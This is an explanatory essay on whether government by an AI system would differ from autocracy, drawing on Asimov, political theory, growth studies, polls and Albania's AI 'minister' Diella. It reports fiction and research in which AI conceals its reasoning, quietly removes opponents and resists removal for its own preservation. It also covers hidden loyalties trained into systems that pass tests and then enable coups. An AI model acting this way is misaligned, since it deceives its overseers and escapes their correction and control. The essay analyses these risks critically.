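# Would Government by a Supercomputer Differ in Substance from Autocracy?

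## What is an algorithmic ruler, and what makes a government an autocracy?

An algorithmic ruler is an AI system whose decisions on a state's laws, taxes and spending are final in practice. No state has one. Proponents hope it would govern more wisely and steal less than human rulers. Critics answer that such a government would be an autocracy with better tools. They argue that somebody must choose the machine's goals, that nobody could remove it, and that no single centre holds the knowledge needed to govern.

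"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), anticipates much of this dispute. In 2052, four computers called the Machines direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. Unemployment, famine and war have ended. Humans still hold political office, and the highest official, World Co-ordinator Stephen Byerley, has noticed small faults that should not occur. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain has fallen short. Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines, is ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

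The robot psychologist Susan Calvin gives Byerley a different explanation. The Machines treat disobedience as data and adjust their next answers to allow for it, so in effect nobody can disobey. She says the faults are deliberate. Each has cost a member of the Society his factory or his post, because the Machines calculate that their own destruction would harm humanity more than anything else could. They keep the reason secret because knowing it would make people unhappy. Calvin admits that she is guessing. Byerley finds the idea horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

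Before she spoke, Byerley had planned to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from every responsible position and demand an oath from new applicants, which would have infringed some civil liberties. Most readers would recognise that as autocratic. The Machines achieve the same end more gently, by removing people from their positions one at a time, and those people find other work. Do this gentleness and the peace and plenty under the Machines make their government different in kind from autocracy, or is it only a well-run autocracy?

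### Autocracy and its neighbours

Autocracy is government in which one person or a small group holds final power and the governed cannot remove them by regular means. A prime minister with a large majority may get her way on nearly everything for five years, but she is not an autocrat, because an election can remove her. Autocracies can also hold elections. In an electoral autocracy, as Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) defines the term, citizens choose the chief executive and the legislature in multi-party elections but lack freedoms, such as those of association or expression, that would make the elections meaningful, free and fair. In a closed autocracy, citizens lack even that choice. Belarus is an example, and the only one in Eastern Europe according to bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*.

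Autocracy, the form of government this report compares with rule by a supercomputer, is more common than democracy. Researchers at V-Dem, a project that rates the world's political regimes, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders. Of the autocracies, 57 were electoral and 35 were closed.

Technocracy is rule by technical experts, who hold office because of their training, not because they were elected. Central banks are a familiar example. As Sorota points out in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, they set interest rates with little direct public involvement. A central bank can still be part of a democracy, where elected politicians appoint its governors and can change its mandate, with varying difficulty.

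Epistocracy, rule by those who know most, is a broader claim because it treats knowledge as grounds for political power in general, not just for a particular job. John Stuart Mill's proposal to give better-educated citizens extra votes is a mild version. The argument for an algorithmic ruler often has the same form. If superior knowledge confers the right to rule, and a machine comes to know more than any person, then the machine has the best claim to rule, and well-informed voters lose their say along with ignorant ones.

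Algocracy is rule by algorithms, whether over one kind of decision or over a whole state. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) traces the word to A. Aneesh, who introduced it in 2006. As an example of algorithmic rule over one kind of decision, the Dutch government used automated systems to police welfare benefits with minimal human intervention. According to Sorota, this led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

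Algocracy is a way of making decisions, while autocracy concerns where final power lies, so a state could have either without the other. Tagiew treats algocracy as an addition to existing forms of government rather than a form in its own right: in an "algorithm dictatorship" the dictator sets the goals, and in an ideal algocratic democracy the people do. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that algocracy threatens legitimate government in any case, because people cannot take a real part in decisions they cannot follow.

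### A tool, an office-holder or a ruler

Arguments about "AI government" often run together three arrangements that have little in common politically.

In the most ordinary case, a human ruler keeps final power and uses AI as a tool for tasks such as forecasting revenue, drafting regulations or watching a population. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes computing as both strengthening the exchange of knowledge that democracies depend on and supplying some of the most sophisticated tools of coercion ever devised. Buying such tools does not end a dictatorship or, at least at first, a parliamentary government.

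An AI system may also hold a delegated office, in which a human authority assigns it a class of decisions and can take them back. In 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister assigned public contracts to Diella, an AI "minister". The kind of regime depends on who delegated the power and who can recall it.

A machine is an algorithmic ruler only if, in practice, no human authority reviews or recalls its decisions. Practice matters because a constitution may describe one arrangement while the country lives under another. Asimov's regional governors all think of the Machine as something less than a ruler. One calls it a labour-saving device that his region could do without, and another insists that it is only a tool. A third says more candidly that his own job is largely a sinecure, since the Machine does all the work. If Calvin is right, they all hold office under a government that none of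 them can overrule, although their titles and the elections behind them would not show this.

Sorota describes how a real institution could drift the same way. Officials with a backlog and a tight budget adopt an algorithm because it looks objective. Its recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The clerk meant to catch its mistakes seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages deviation and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. Citizens in such a state would still vote, but their ballots would "merely reshuffle the supervisory committee overseeing an automated empire". The Dutch case lends some support to the idea that this can happen in a single branch of administration. The claim that it would happen to a whole state is conjecture, since an agency answers to ministers, courts and a parliament outside it, and in the Dutch case a government did fall.

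In 2026, governments use AI mostly as a tool. According to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), AI systems help governments allocate resources and increasingly inform the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. No AI system rules a state, though a few people would like one to. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 with a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT, later founded an organisation that aims to give AI systems direct responsibility for governing decisions.

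### How an AI system comes to have an objective

An objective is the goal or measure an AI system uses to rank possible actions. Its source matters a good deal in politics, and the popular picture of a programmer typing in the rules is out of date.

That picture fits older software. Tax offices have used rule-based systems for decades, and a person wrote every rule in them, such as which rate applies above a given income. A taxpayer who disputes the result can, in principle, trace it to a line of the program and to whoever approved that line.

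Developers build present-day AI systems differently, by training them. They choose a set of examples and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well. A large language model has billions of these numbers. It first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Its developers then train it further on judgements, made by people or other models, about which of its answers are better. Some developers also write principles in plain language, for instance about honesty or about requests the system should refuse, and use them to grade its answers during training. Finally, whoever deploys the system gives it instructions for the job, also in plain language.

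All these steps together produce the system's objective. Nobody has written it out in full, and nobody can yet read it reliably from the numbers, so developers infer it from how the system behaves in tests. Tagiew is right that algorithms have no goals unless engineers introduce them. But engineers can introduce unintended goals when they train a system, and may discover them only when it meets a situation its training did not cover.

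Asimov imagined something close to this. The manufacturer's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being. The Machines serve everyone at once, and according to Calvin, their First Law has become a ban on harming humanity, which permits some harm to a particular engineer or factory owner. No one at the company decided on this change, and no one there can check it, because the Machines' circuits were developed in ten steps, each based on calculations by the previous generation.

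Much depends on where an algorithmic ruler's objective comes from, as Tagiew's sketch of automated law-making shows. The software starts from a set of preferences and searches through possible rules. It predicts each rule's consequences from existing records if there are any, otherwise from data on people's behaviour, from experiments or from a simulated population. It keeps the rules that serve the preferences and blocks those that would undermine them. Tagiew thinks that fairly narrow AI could do this, and that only the executive, which has to react to surprises such as a pandemic, would need general intelligence. He takes the preferences as given, whether they come from a dictator, an elite or the people, although they cover nearly everything that people fight over in politics.

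### Five tests

Aristotle classified governments by who governs and for whose benefit. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies this classification to a world in which a single AI holds overwhelming power. If the AI's objective agrees with human values, the result is rule by a philosopher king, and if not, tyranny. Who benefits cannot be the only test of a government, because the philosopher king and the tyrant are both sole rulers whom nobody can dismiss. Inoue's scheme also lets the single power be either the AI or the organisation that controls it, so it does not settle which of them rules.

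One test of autocracy is therefore who sets the government's goals. The governor of Europe in Asimov's story remarks that the Machine can only tell people to do what is best for them, and then wonders what that is. Calvin supposes that it might be a pastoral society or one divided into castes, and that the Machines would steer towards it without telling anybody. The governor's question has no technical answer. Pournaras and colleagues note that no established science determines what goal a society should optimise, and that some researchers doubt societies should be optimised at all. Developers, owners, ministers or voters may set the goals, and a government can benefit people greatly without giving them any part in the choice.

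Even a ruler with the best intentions and an agreed goal will govern badly if the facts it needs are known only through skills that people cannot explain, or are scattered among millions of people. The Machines, for example, cannot replace the cotton industry's buyers, who pull a tuft from a bale, tease it out, listen to it crackle, perhaps touch it with the tongue, and then assign the bale to one of about a dozen classes. The buyers cannot explain how they do it, so there is nothing to enter as data.

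All governments make mistakes, but they differ in how those mistakes are discovered and who can correct them. Byerley's staff showed the Machine its own decision on steel and the overproduction that followed, and asked for an explanation. It replied that the matter allowed no explanation. Nobody outside the Machine could tell whether the overproduction was a mistake or a deliberate policy, so they could not know what correction to ask for.

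The remaining question is who can remove the ruler, by voting it out, switching it off or rewriting its objective. Byerley holds the highest office on Earth, but Calvin predicts that any move he makes against the Society will fail, because the Machines are already dealing with it and control the economy through which he would have to act. Inoue relies on the theory of instrumental convergence, according to which highly capable AI systems will tend to protect their own existence whatever their main goal, since a system that no longer runs cannot pursue it. This is a prediction about machines more capable than today's, not a finding about a government. If it is correct, even a ruler with a benevolent objective would be hard to remove, as the Machines are in the story.

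Whether people can remove their ruler is part of the definition of autocracy. The other tests concern how much they would lose by giving up that power and what they might gain in return.

Machine rule differs in substance from autocracy if it differs on at least one of these five points. Greater speed or efficiency alone does not count. If a dictator's tax office starts processing returns in a second instead of a month, his subjects still have the same ruler, with the same goals and the same hold on office. More computing power could make a difference in substance if it let a central authority know things that no central authority has ever known, because knowledge is one of the five points. A difference in substance could also be for the worse, since a machine, unlike a human autocrat, need not die.

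## Why might a machine govern better than a human autocrat?

Autocrats do much of their harm because they are human. They enrich their relatives, fear what will happen to them out of office, grow old, die without an agreed heir and make exceptions for their friends. Elections, term limits and audits exist largely because people expect rulers to behave like this. Defenders of a machine ruler can argue that if it had none of these motives or weaknesses, the safeguards would be a heavy burden and protect against very little, and its rule would differ in kind from a dictator's.

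Suharto governed Indonesia for three decades of mostly fast growth, while his children built business empires on state licences and monopolies. A machine has no children to enrich, but its objective could make it just as partial. If developers trained it to raise the profits of state companies, it might favour those companies as steadily as Suharto favoured his children. The people who build and own it also have families, so the temptation to enrich relatives may pass from the ruler to them.

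An autocrat who has jailed or killed his opponents can expect the same from whoever replaces him, which gives him a reason to do almost anything to stay in power. Nobody can imprison a machine, but a ruler can cling to office without being afraid. If the theory of instrumental convergence is right, a highly capable machine would tend to do so. Whether a machine would leave office more readily than a dictator depends on how its developers trained it and whether the training worked.

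Human autocracies also handle succession badly. A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, but if he names nobody, others may fight for power when he dies. Stalin left no agreed successor when he died in March 1953, and by the end of the year his colleagues had executed Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former security chief. Software does not grow senile, and a copy can take over when hardware fails. But society changes, so developers would have to retrain or replace the machine, and a struggle over who controlled the new version would be a succession crisis. A machine could avoid that struggle by designing its own successor, as Asimov's Machines do, but then humans would have no say in what ruled them next.

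Some evidence supports the claim that a machine would apply one rule to every case. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, cites research in which automated hiring programs were 50% more accurate than people at picking the best candidates. Another program chose 26% more African American and Hispanic applicants than human recruiters did. Hughes concedes that sentencing algorithms have done less to remove bias, because they rely on reoffending records that reflect a racist society. Applying a rule uniformly also repeats any errors in it. Consistency depends on the design as well, since tax software gives the same answer to the same figures every time, whereas a language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. Human autocrats can also apply general rules without a computer, as Napoleon did when he rationalised French law.

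### Sætra's defence of a machine technocracy

Even an incorruptible and consistent machine would need goals. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) has humans set the goals and the machine work out how to reach them and carry that out. His argument has three premises. First, a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are. Second, it should adopt the policies that best meet that standard. Third, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, including complex macroeconomic questions. Sætra does not think AI can do this yet, and says his argument is void until it can.

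He imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin to keep engineering out of the discussion. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it significantly outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether a society should use it.

One of the five objections Sætra considers draws on Aristotle, who held that people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics. On this view, a machine that governed for them would diminish them even if it governed well. Sætra answers that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are politically active today. More of them might take part if politics dealt only with basic values, since debating values takes less expertise than debating tax schedules.

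Sætra gives a similar answer to the objection that people will not accept a government in which they have no part. Under the machine, all citizens would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from working out the details. He adds that Hobbes derived legitimacy from a contract that gives people security and does not require them to take part in government. Sætra also points to WeBuildAI, a project that involved people in designing an algorithm for a food-donation transport service. The service became more efficient, and people perceived its results as fairer.

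Some people hold that only humans can make moral decisions, so computers should not decide anything that affects human welfare. Sætra thinks this argument is too broad, since it would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He adds that if a machine cannot be moral, it cannot be immoral either, which may be an advantage over politicians. This second reply is weaker, because immoral people could still use the machine for their own ends.

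On opacity, Sætra argues that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that citizens could judge a machine by its results. Danaher had rejected this kind of answer, arguing that an existing fault does not justify a worse version of it. Sætra replies that he claims only that a machine would improve on present government. The last objection is that nobody is clearly accountable when a machine decides. Sætra proposes holding its producers legally responsible or appointing a human council to supervise it.

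He makes all this conditional on humans being able to monitor the system, step in when it fails and scale it back. He mentions that many machine-learning models ran into trouble during the Covid-19 pandemic because people stopped behaving as they had in the training data. Citizens must also keep democratic control of society's basic values, through a reduced form of representative democracy or through new kinds of participation. He largely leaves aside privacy, bias and the loss of freedom.

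A machine that humans can overrule and scale back holds a delegated office, so Sætra's conditions stop it from being an algorithmic ruler. But those conditions might not hold in practice. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that in Poland, the clerks who were supposed to review an AI system's recommendations on employment resources questioned fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may have been good, but a council supervising a system nobody understands would find it hard to tell whether it was agreeing because the recommendations were good or out of habit.

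### Two more cautious positions

Hughes places machine rule in a long line of hopes for an enlightened sovereign, such as Frederick II of Prussia or Catherine the Great. The modern argument for an "AI sovereign" starts from the prediction that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will dominate human affairs. Because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be catastrophic, proponents argue that people should design it carefully to protect human interests. In the version proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and were closer to their ideal selves. Hughes compares this to the Communist Party's claim to know workers' true interests better than the workers did.

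He expects AI sovereigns, like human ones, to have interests contrary to those of the people they govern. He would prefer machinery that has no consciousness or will of its own and is under democratic control, along with digital tools that let citizens watch their governments and corporations. He is wary of an AI sovereign but not of algorithmic governance, and he calls the steady replacement of human government with it "desirable and inevitable".

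In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović (2021) proposes using AI to help replace democracy. He argues that most voters lack the knowledge that political decisions require, and notes that nobody proposes a popular vote on which drugs to approve. He also argues that elected politicians distort the truth to keep their jobs. But he says that proposals for AI to make legislative decisions "should be firmly rejected", at least while AI is not sentient, because such decisions involve value judgements that nobody can formalise even in principle.

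Arandjelović gives AI a more modest role, such as running games in which people try out differently constituted parliaments. He has in mind a mixed government, with democratic decisions in some areas, bodies of the best qualified in others and perhaps randomly chosen bodies elsewhere. Although he opposes democracy, he leaves both lawmaking and the power of removal to humans, and citizens could suspend the government by calling a referendum.

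### Plato's guardians and Dahl's reply

The search for a ruler with nothing to gain from ruling goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer and dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. He argues that philosophers should rule because they know where the city ought to go. He also bars his guardians from owning land or handling gold or silver, and has them hold partners and children in common, so that none of them has a household to enrich. He hoped law and upbringing would produce the disinterested ruler that others now hope to engineer. Even so, he expected the city to decline eventually because of an error that a computer might have avoided: the guardians would miscalculate the right times for breeding and produce unfit heirs.

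The political scientist Robert Dahl examined this tradition, which he called guardianship, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He argued that guardians would deserve power only if they knew what is good for people, knew how to bring it about, and were willing to do it. He doubted that people with unchecked power would stay willing for long. He also pointed out that experts usually know a narrow field, while most policies involve several. Both doubts concern human limits that a sufficiently capable and well-built machine might not have.

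Other parts of Dahl's case would apply to any kind of ruler. He denied that there is a science of the good comparable to physics, and he argued that decisions that seem technical contain moral ones, with nuclear strategy as his leading example. This creates a difficulty for Sætra's division of labour. If citizens tell a machine to raise growth and reduce inequality, it must still decide in thousands of separate cases how much of one to give up for the other, and those decisions are a large part of governing. Greater intelligence would help only if there were a correct answer to find. Even then, citizens who could not check the answer would have to take it on trust.

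Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can refuse the next treatment or find another doctor. People under guardians can do neither, and they lose the chance to develop the moral and political judgement that comes with governing themselves. The philosopher David Estlund argues separately that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. Even if a machine resolved Dahl's doubts about character and competence, his objection to unchecked rule would remain, because the people it governed would still have given up control.

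### The record of benevolent autocrats

Human autocrats, unlike machines, have a record of governing. Admirers of benevolent autocracy often cite Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, under whom a poor port became a rich city. But one success does not show that Lee caused it, or that other unchecked rulers would do as well.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, tested whether leaders affect economic growth. Comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because a bad economy can itself bring a leader down. Jones and Olken instead compared growth before and after 57 leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five in six, raised annual growth by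 about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies and hard to detect in democracies.

This supports arguments both for and against machine rule. An unchecked ruler can do a great deal of good or damage. The damage that Jones and Olken measured ended when the ruler died, but a country could not expect to outlive a bad machine.

William Easterly, in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), doubts that people can identify good rulers. Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies account for many of the spectacular successes and many of the disasters. But Easterly found that growth varied far more within individual leaders' terms than between leaders, so a leader's skill probably does not explain most of the variation. He attributes the belief in benevolent autocrats partly to a mistake about probability. People see that many economic miracles happened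 under autocrats and wrongly conclude that an autocrat is likely to produce one. His result is compatible with Jones and Olken's, since leaders can matter even when growth figures are too noisy to show which ones were good. It also weakens Sætra's proposal to judge a machine by results, because several good years might be weak evidence that it governed well.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, estimates that becoming a democracy raised a country's income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. The economists used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during a slump, so a simple comparison could mistake the slump, or the recovery from it, for an effect of democracy. To avoid this, they allowed for each country's earlier path of income and, in a separate test, used regional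 waves of democratisation to estimate the effect. The estimate is an average, and some autocracies have grown much faster than most democracies.

None of these studies includes a machine, and what they imply about one depends on why autocracies did worse. An honest machine might do as well as a democracy if the main reason was theft by rulers, but it would have the same handicap as a human autocrat if the main reason was that nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes or that investors feared arbitrary power. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracies invested more, educated more children and suffered less unrest, but their data cannot show how much of this would continue under a machine. A machine does have one advantage over every human autocrat so far, which is that engineers could test many candidates before giving any of them power and then copy the best one, although they would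 also copy any fault they had missed.

### Public support for machine rule

Public support for government by AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 2,505 American adults how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Only 4% said a big role and 23% a small one, while 60% said none at all and 13% were unsure. Respondents were much more willing to use AI as a tool, with 70% wanting it to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims.

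That autumn, Rasmussen Reports and StoppingSocialism.com polled 1,496 likely American voters under 40 and got a very different result. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that the question began by telling respondents that many Americans were unhappy with government officials and politicians. It then proposed taking power from most human lawmakers, if AI continued to improve, and giving an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of the respondents, 41% supported the proposal and 49% opposed it. The age limit and the one-sided introduction make the poll a poor guide to what Americans in general think.

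European headlines about replacing politicians are based on an older survey by Spain's IE University. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports that 51% of the 2,769 respondents supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. People could support that proposal without wanting a parliament with no humans. Opinion differed widely between countries. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of British respondents opposed the idea, while 75% of Chinese respondents supported it. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, 90% of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI, though the question was about work, not government.

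The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, asked separately about AI's competence and its authority in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but two-thirds were under 35 and all were internet users, so they do not represent the world's population. Although 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them as their preferred way to make community decisions, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, which is close to what Sætra assumes about his magical box, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

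## Who would hold power behind the machine?

If an AI governed a country, a company or government agency would have trained it, and somebody would own its computers and write its instructions. Polls about AI government can leave these people out of the question. Critics argue that they would be the real rulers and the machine a front for them. If so, the country would still be an autocracy, but the autocrat would be hidden from the public.

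### Points of control

A person could steer an AI system from several positions.

| Point of control | What it lets its holder do |
|---|---|
| Training | Choose the examples and the measure of success, and so tilt thousands of later decisions without announcing a policy |
| Instructions | Change policy overnight by editing a text in plain language |
| Data | Decide what the machine knows about the country, for instance by leaving out one province's unemployment figures |
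| Computers and model files | Switch the machine off, threaten to do so, or run an altered copy in private |
| Updates | Replace the ruler with a different one under the same name |
| Execution | Delay, ignore or alter the machine's orders before they reach the police or the treasury |

A court can order a government to publish the machine's written instructions. A bias from training is much harder to find, but training is also an imprecise way to control a machine, since its results can surprise the developers. The critics' claim therefore depends on the makers being able to direct the machine, because they could hardly rule through one they did not control.

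Different people can hold these powers. If a parliament wrote the instructions, an independent agency ran the computers and a rival company inspected every update, none of them could direct the state alone. The machine becomes a front when one person or a coordinated group holds most of these powers, or when somebody secretly holds one.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania was the first country to give an AI system, Diella, a minister's title. Diella began as a virtual assistant that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) put on e-Albania, the website that offers 95% of the government's services, in late 2023. Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that by April 2025 it could issue documents such as family certificates within seconds. AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

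On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which Rama promised would be "100% free of corruption". He liked to point out that Diella had no cousins, in a country where officials often favour their relatives. Euronews Albania's *Rama* quotes him as adding that Diella "doesn't care if she gets fired".

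DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that the president approved on 15 September. The president instead gave Rama responsibility for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Three days later Rama played parliament a recorded video in which the avatar, in traditional dress, said it had no ambitions or personal interests. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that they boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

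In October Rama took Diella to a conference in Berlin, where the moderator asked it what it thought of him. According to Periskopi's *“is visionary leader” Diella praises Rama in Berlin* (2025), the avatar praised his leadership and his openness to experiment. Rama replied that Diella was his daughter and that "she is very loyal to her father". He was presumably joking, but AKSHI, which built and runs Diella, reports directly to him. Nicole Anliker of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* writes that nobody outside the government knows what data Diella uses, who supervises it or by what criteria it would decide.

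In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama says the project is meant to redesign "the exercise of administrative discretion", because officials who buy roads and medicines have too much room to favour their friends. Kaso described plans for Diella to draft the terms of a tender, propose who may bid and estimate the highest acceptable price from past contracts and tax and customs data. A human would accept or reject each suggestion and bear the responsibility. This could restrain a corrupt official in a ministry, but it would also move discretion to whoever configures Diella. A person who controls the eligibility rules can often decide who wins a tender before any bid arrives.

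In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people in a bid-rigging case and placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest, the Tirana Times reports. They accuse senior AKSHI officials of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them cash in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports seizure orders for assets worth over €40 million. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two agency heads but had not indicted anyone. Rama rejected calls to resign and, according to Kosmo, replied that AKSHI had saved citizens more than €600 million and 7,000 years of queuing.

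Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. In September 2026 Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* reported no sign that anyone had used the system for wrongdoing. There had been little opportunity to do so. BIRN, a reporting network, had found that same month that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the public procurement agency told it that her colleagues had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The allegations matter because, if they are true, the people who controlled Diella's training, data and updates were rigging contracts while Rama was presenting it as incorruptible. The program's lack of relatives does not prevent nepotism by the people who run it.

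Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the president's two decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a ministerial structure without any basis in the constitution. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports. The court published its reasoning on 9 November.

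According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the majority held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. The 39 members had no standing to bring a dispute between state institutions because they had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers. The court also could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office. In the majority's view, Diella was a software platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, not a minister. The court therefore never decided whether the arrangement was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses.

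The judges did set limits for the future, writing that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gives that power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Two dissenting judges thought the court should have decided the case on its merits, because a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility, and because a government that presents software as a minister is doing more than managing its image. The majority's reasoning has the awkward result that nobody could contest Diella's appointment as a minister because, legally, Diella had never become one.

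In November 2026, while presenting a new system of centralised purchasing, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his assurance that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

Diella supports the critics' claim that a person would still control a machine given a grand title, and Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella in much the same way. It is weaker evidence about rule by an algorithm, because nobody has yet let Diella decide anything important.

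### A machine that nobody can redirect

If engineers built an algorithmic ruler and then destroyed every means of altering it, nobody would hold power behind the machine. Plutarch tells a similar story about Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, who made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he came back from Delphi, and then starved himself to death there so that the oath would never lapse.

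A machine that set taxes, wrote laws and interpreted its own objective would take over work that a constitution leaves to people. Its defenders could still argue that it would resemble a constitution more than a king, since Germany's Basic Law contains principles that no majority may amend, and Germany is not an autocracy. But those principles cover only a few matters. Elected politicians handle ordinary politics, and human judges decide what the principles mean in new cases. Sparta likewise still had kings, elders and magistrates.

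A machine that no one can alter is neither a person nor a small group, so its rule might not strictly count as autocracy. But the people it governed still could not remove it, so for them, destroying the machine's controls would replace a hidden autocrat with a mechanical one. The engineers would also have exercised extraordinary power once, by choosing a government for everyone born afterwards.

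People outside the project would also struggle to confirm that the controls were gone, because a machine that nobody can redirect looks the same to them as one that somebody can still redirect in secret. Openly keeping control is risky too, because whoever can correct the machine's mistakes can also use it for private ends. Whether this dilemma can be resolved depends on whether the governed themselves could hold the power to correct the machine.

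### Why autocrats need other people

A human autocrat has final power only as long as enough people carry out his orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Selectorate theory uses this dependence to explain how rulers in general behave. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The coalition may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

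The leader raises revenue and spends it either on private rewards for the coalition or on public goods, such as roads and courts, that everybody can use. If he has $1 billion to spend on staying in office, he can give 1,000 supporters $1 million each, but he can give 10 million supporters only $100 each, and they would gain more from good roads. Leaders with large coalitions provide public goods because that is the cheaper way to keep their jobs.

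The ratio between the two groups determines how loyal supporters are. A general who defects to a challenger may be discarded once the challenger takes power. In the model, his chance of a place in the next coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With 1,000 places and a million possible candidates, the chance is one in a thousand, so he stays loyal even if the ruler pays him modestly. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the book's statistical tests did not separate coalition size from other features of democracy. The four authors accepted the criticism of their method, ran new tests and reported that coalition size still predicted most of the public goods and private benefits they examined.

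Taxpayers restrain a ruler as well. If he takes too much, people work less or hide what they earn, and his revenue falls. Even a selfish autocrat therefore has some reason to keep his subjects healthy, educated and willing to work.

### What AI could do to that dependence

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of many people. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him and, unlike the special forces in Moscow, would not refuse. Someone inside an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a system. That system could pass its tests, enter service across the army and the ministries, and act on the loyalty much later. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use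 them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond. The paper recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable systems.

Their argument concerns systems more capable and more widely deployed than today's. It also depends on the machines being obedient, which is hard to guarantee. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would obstruct a coup better than a frightened conscript would. The danger is greatest when the people who want the coup also decide what the machine will refuse.

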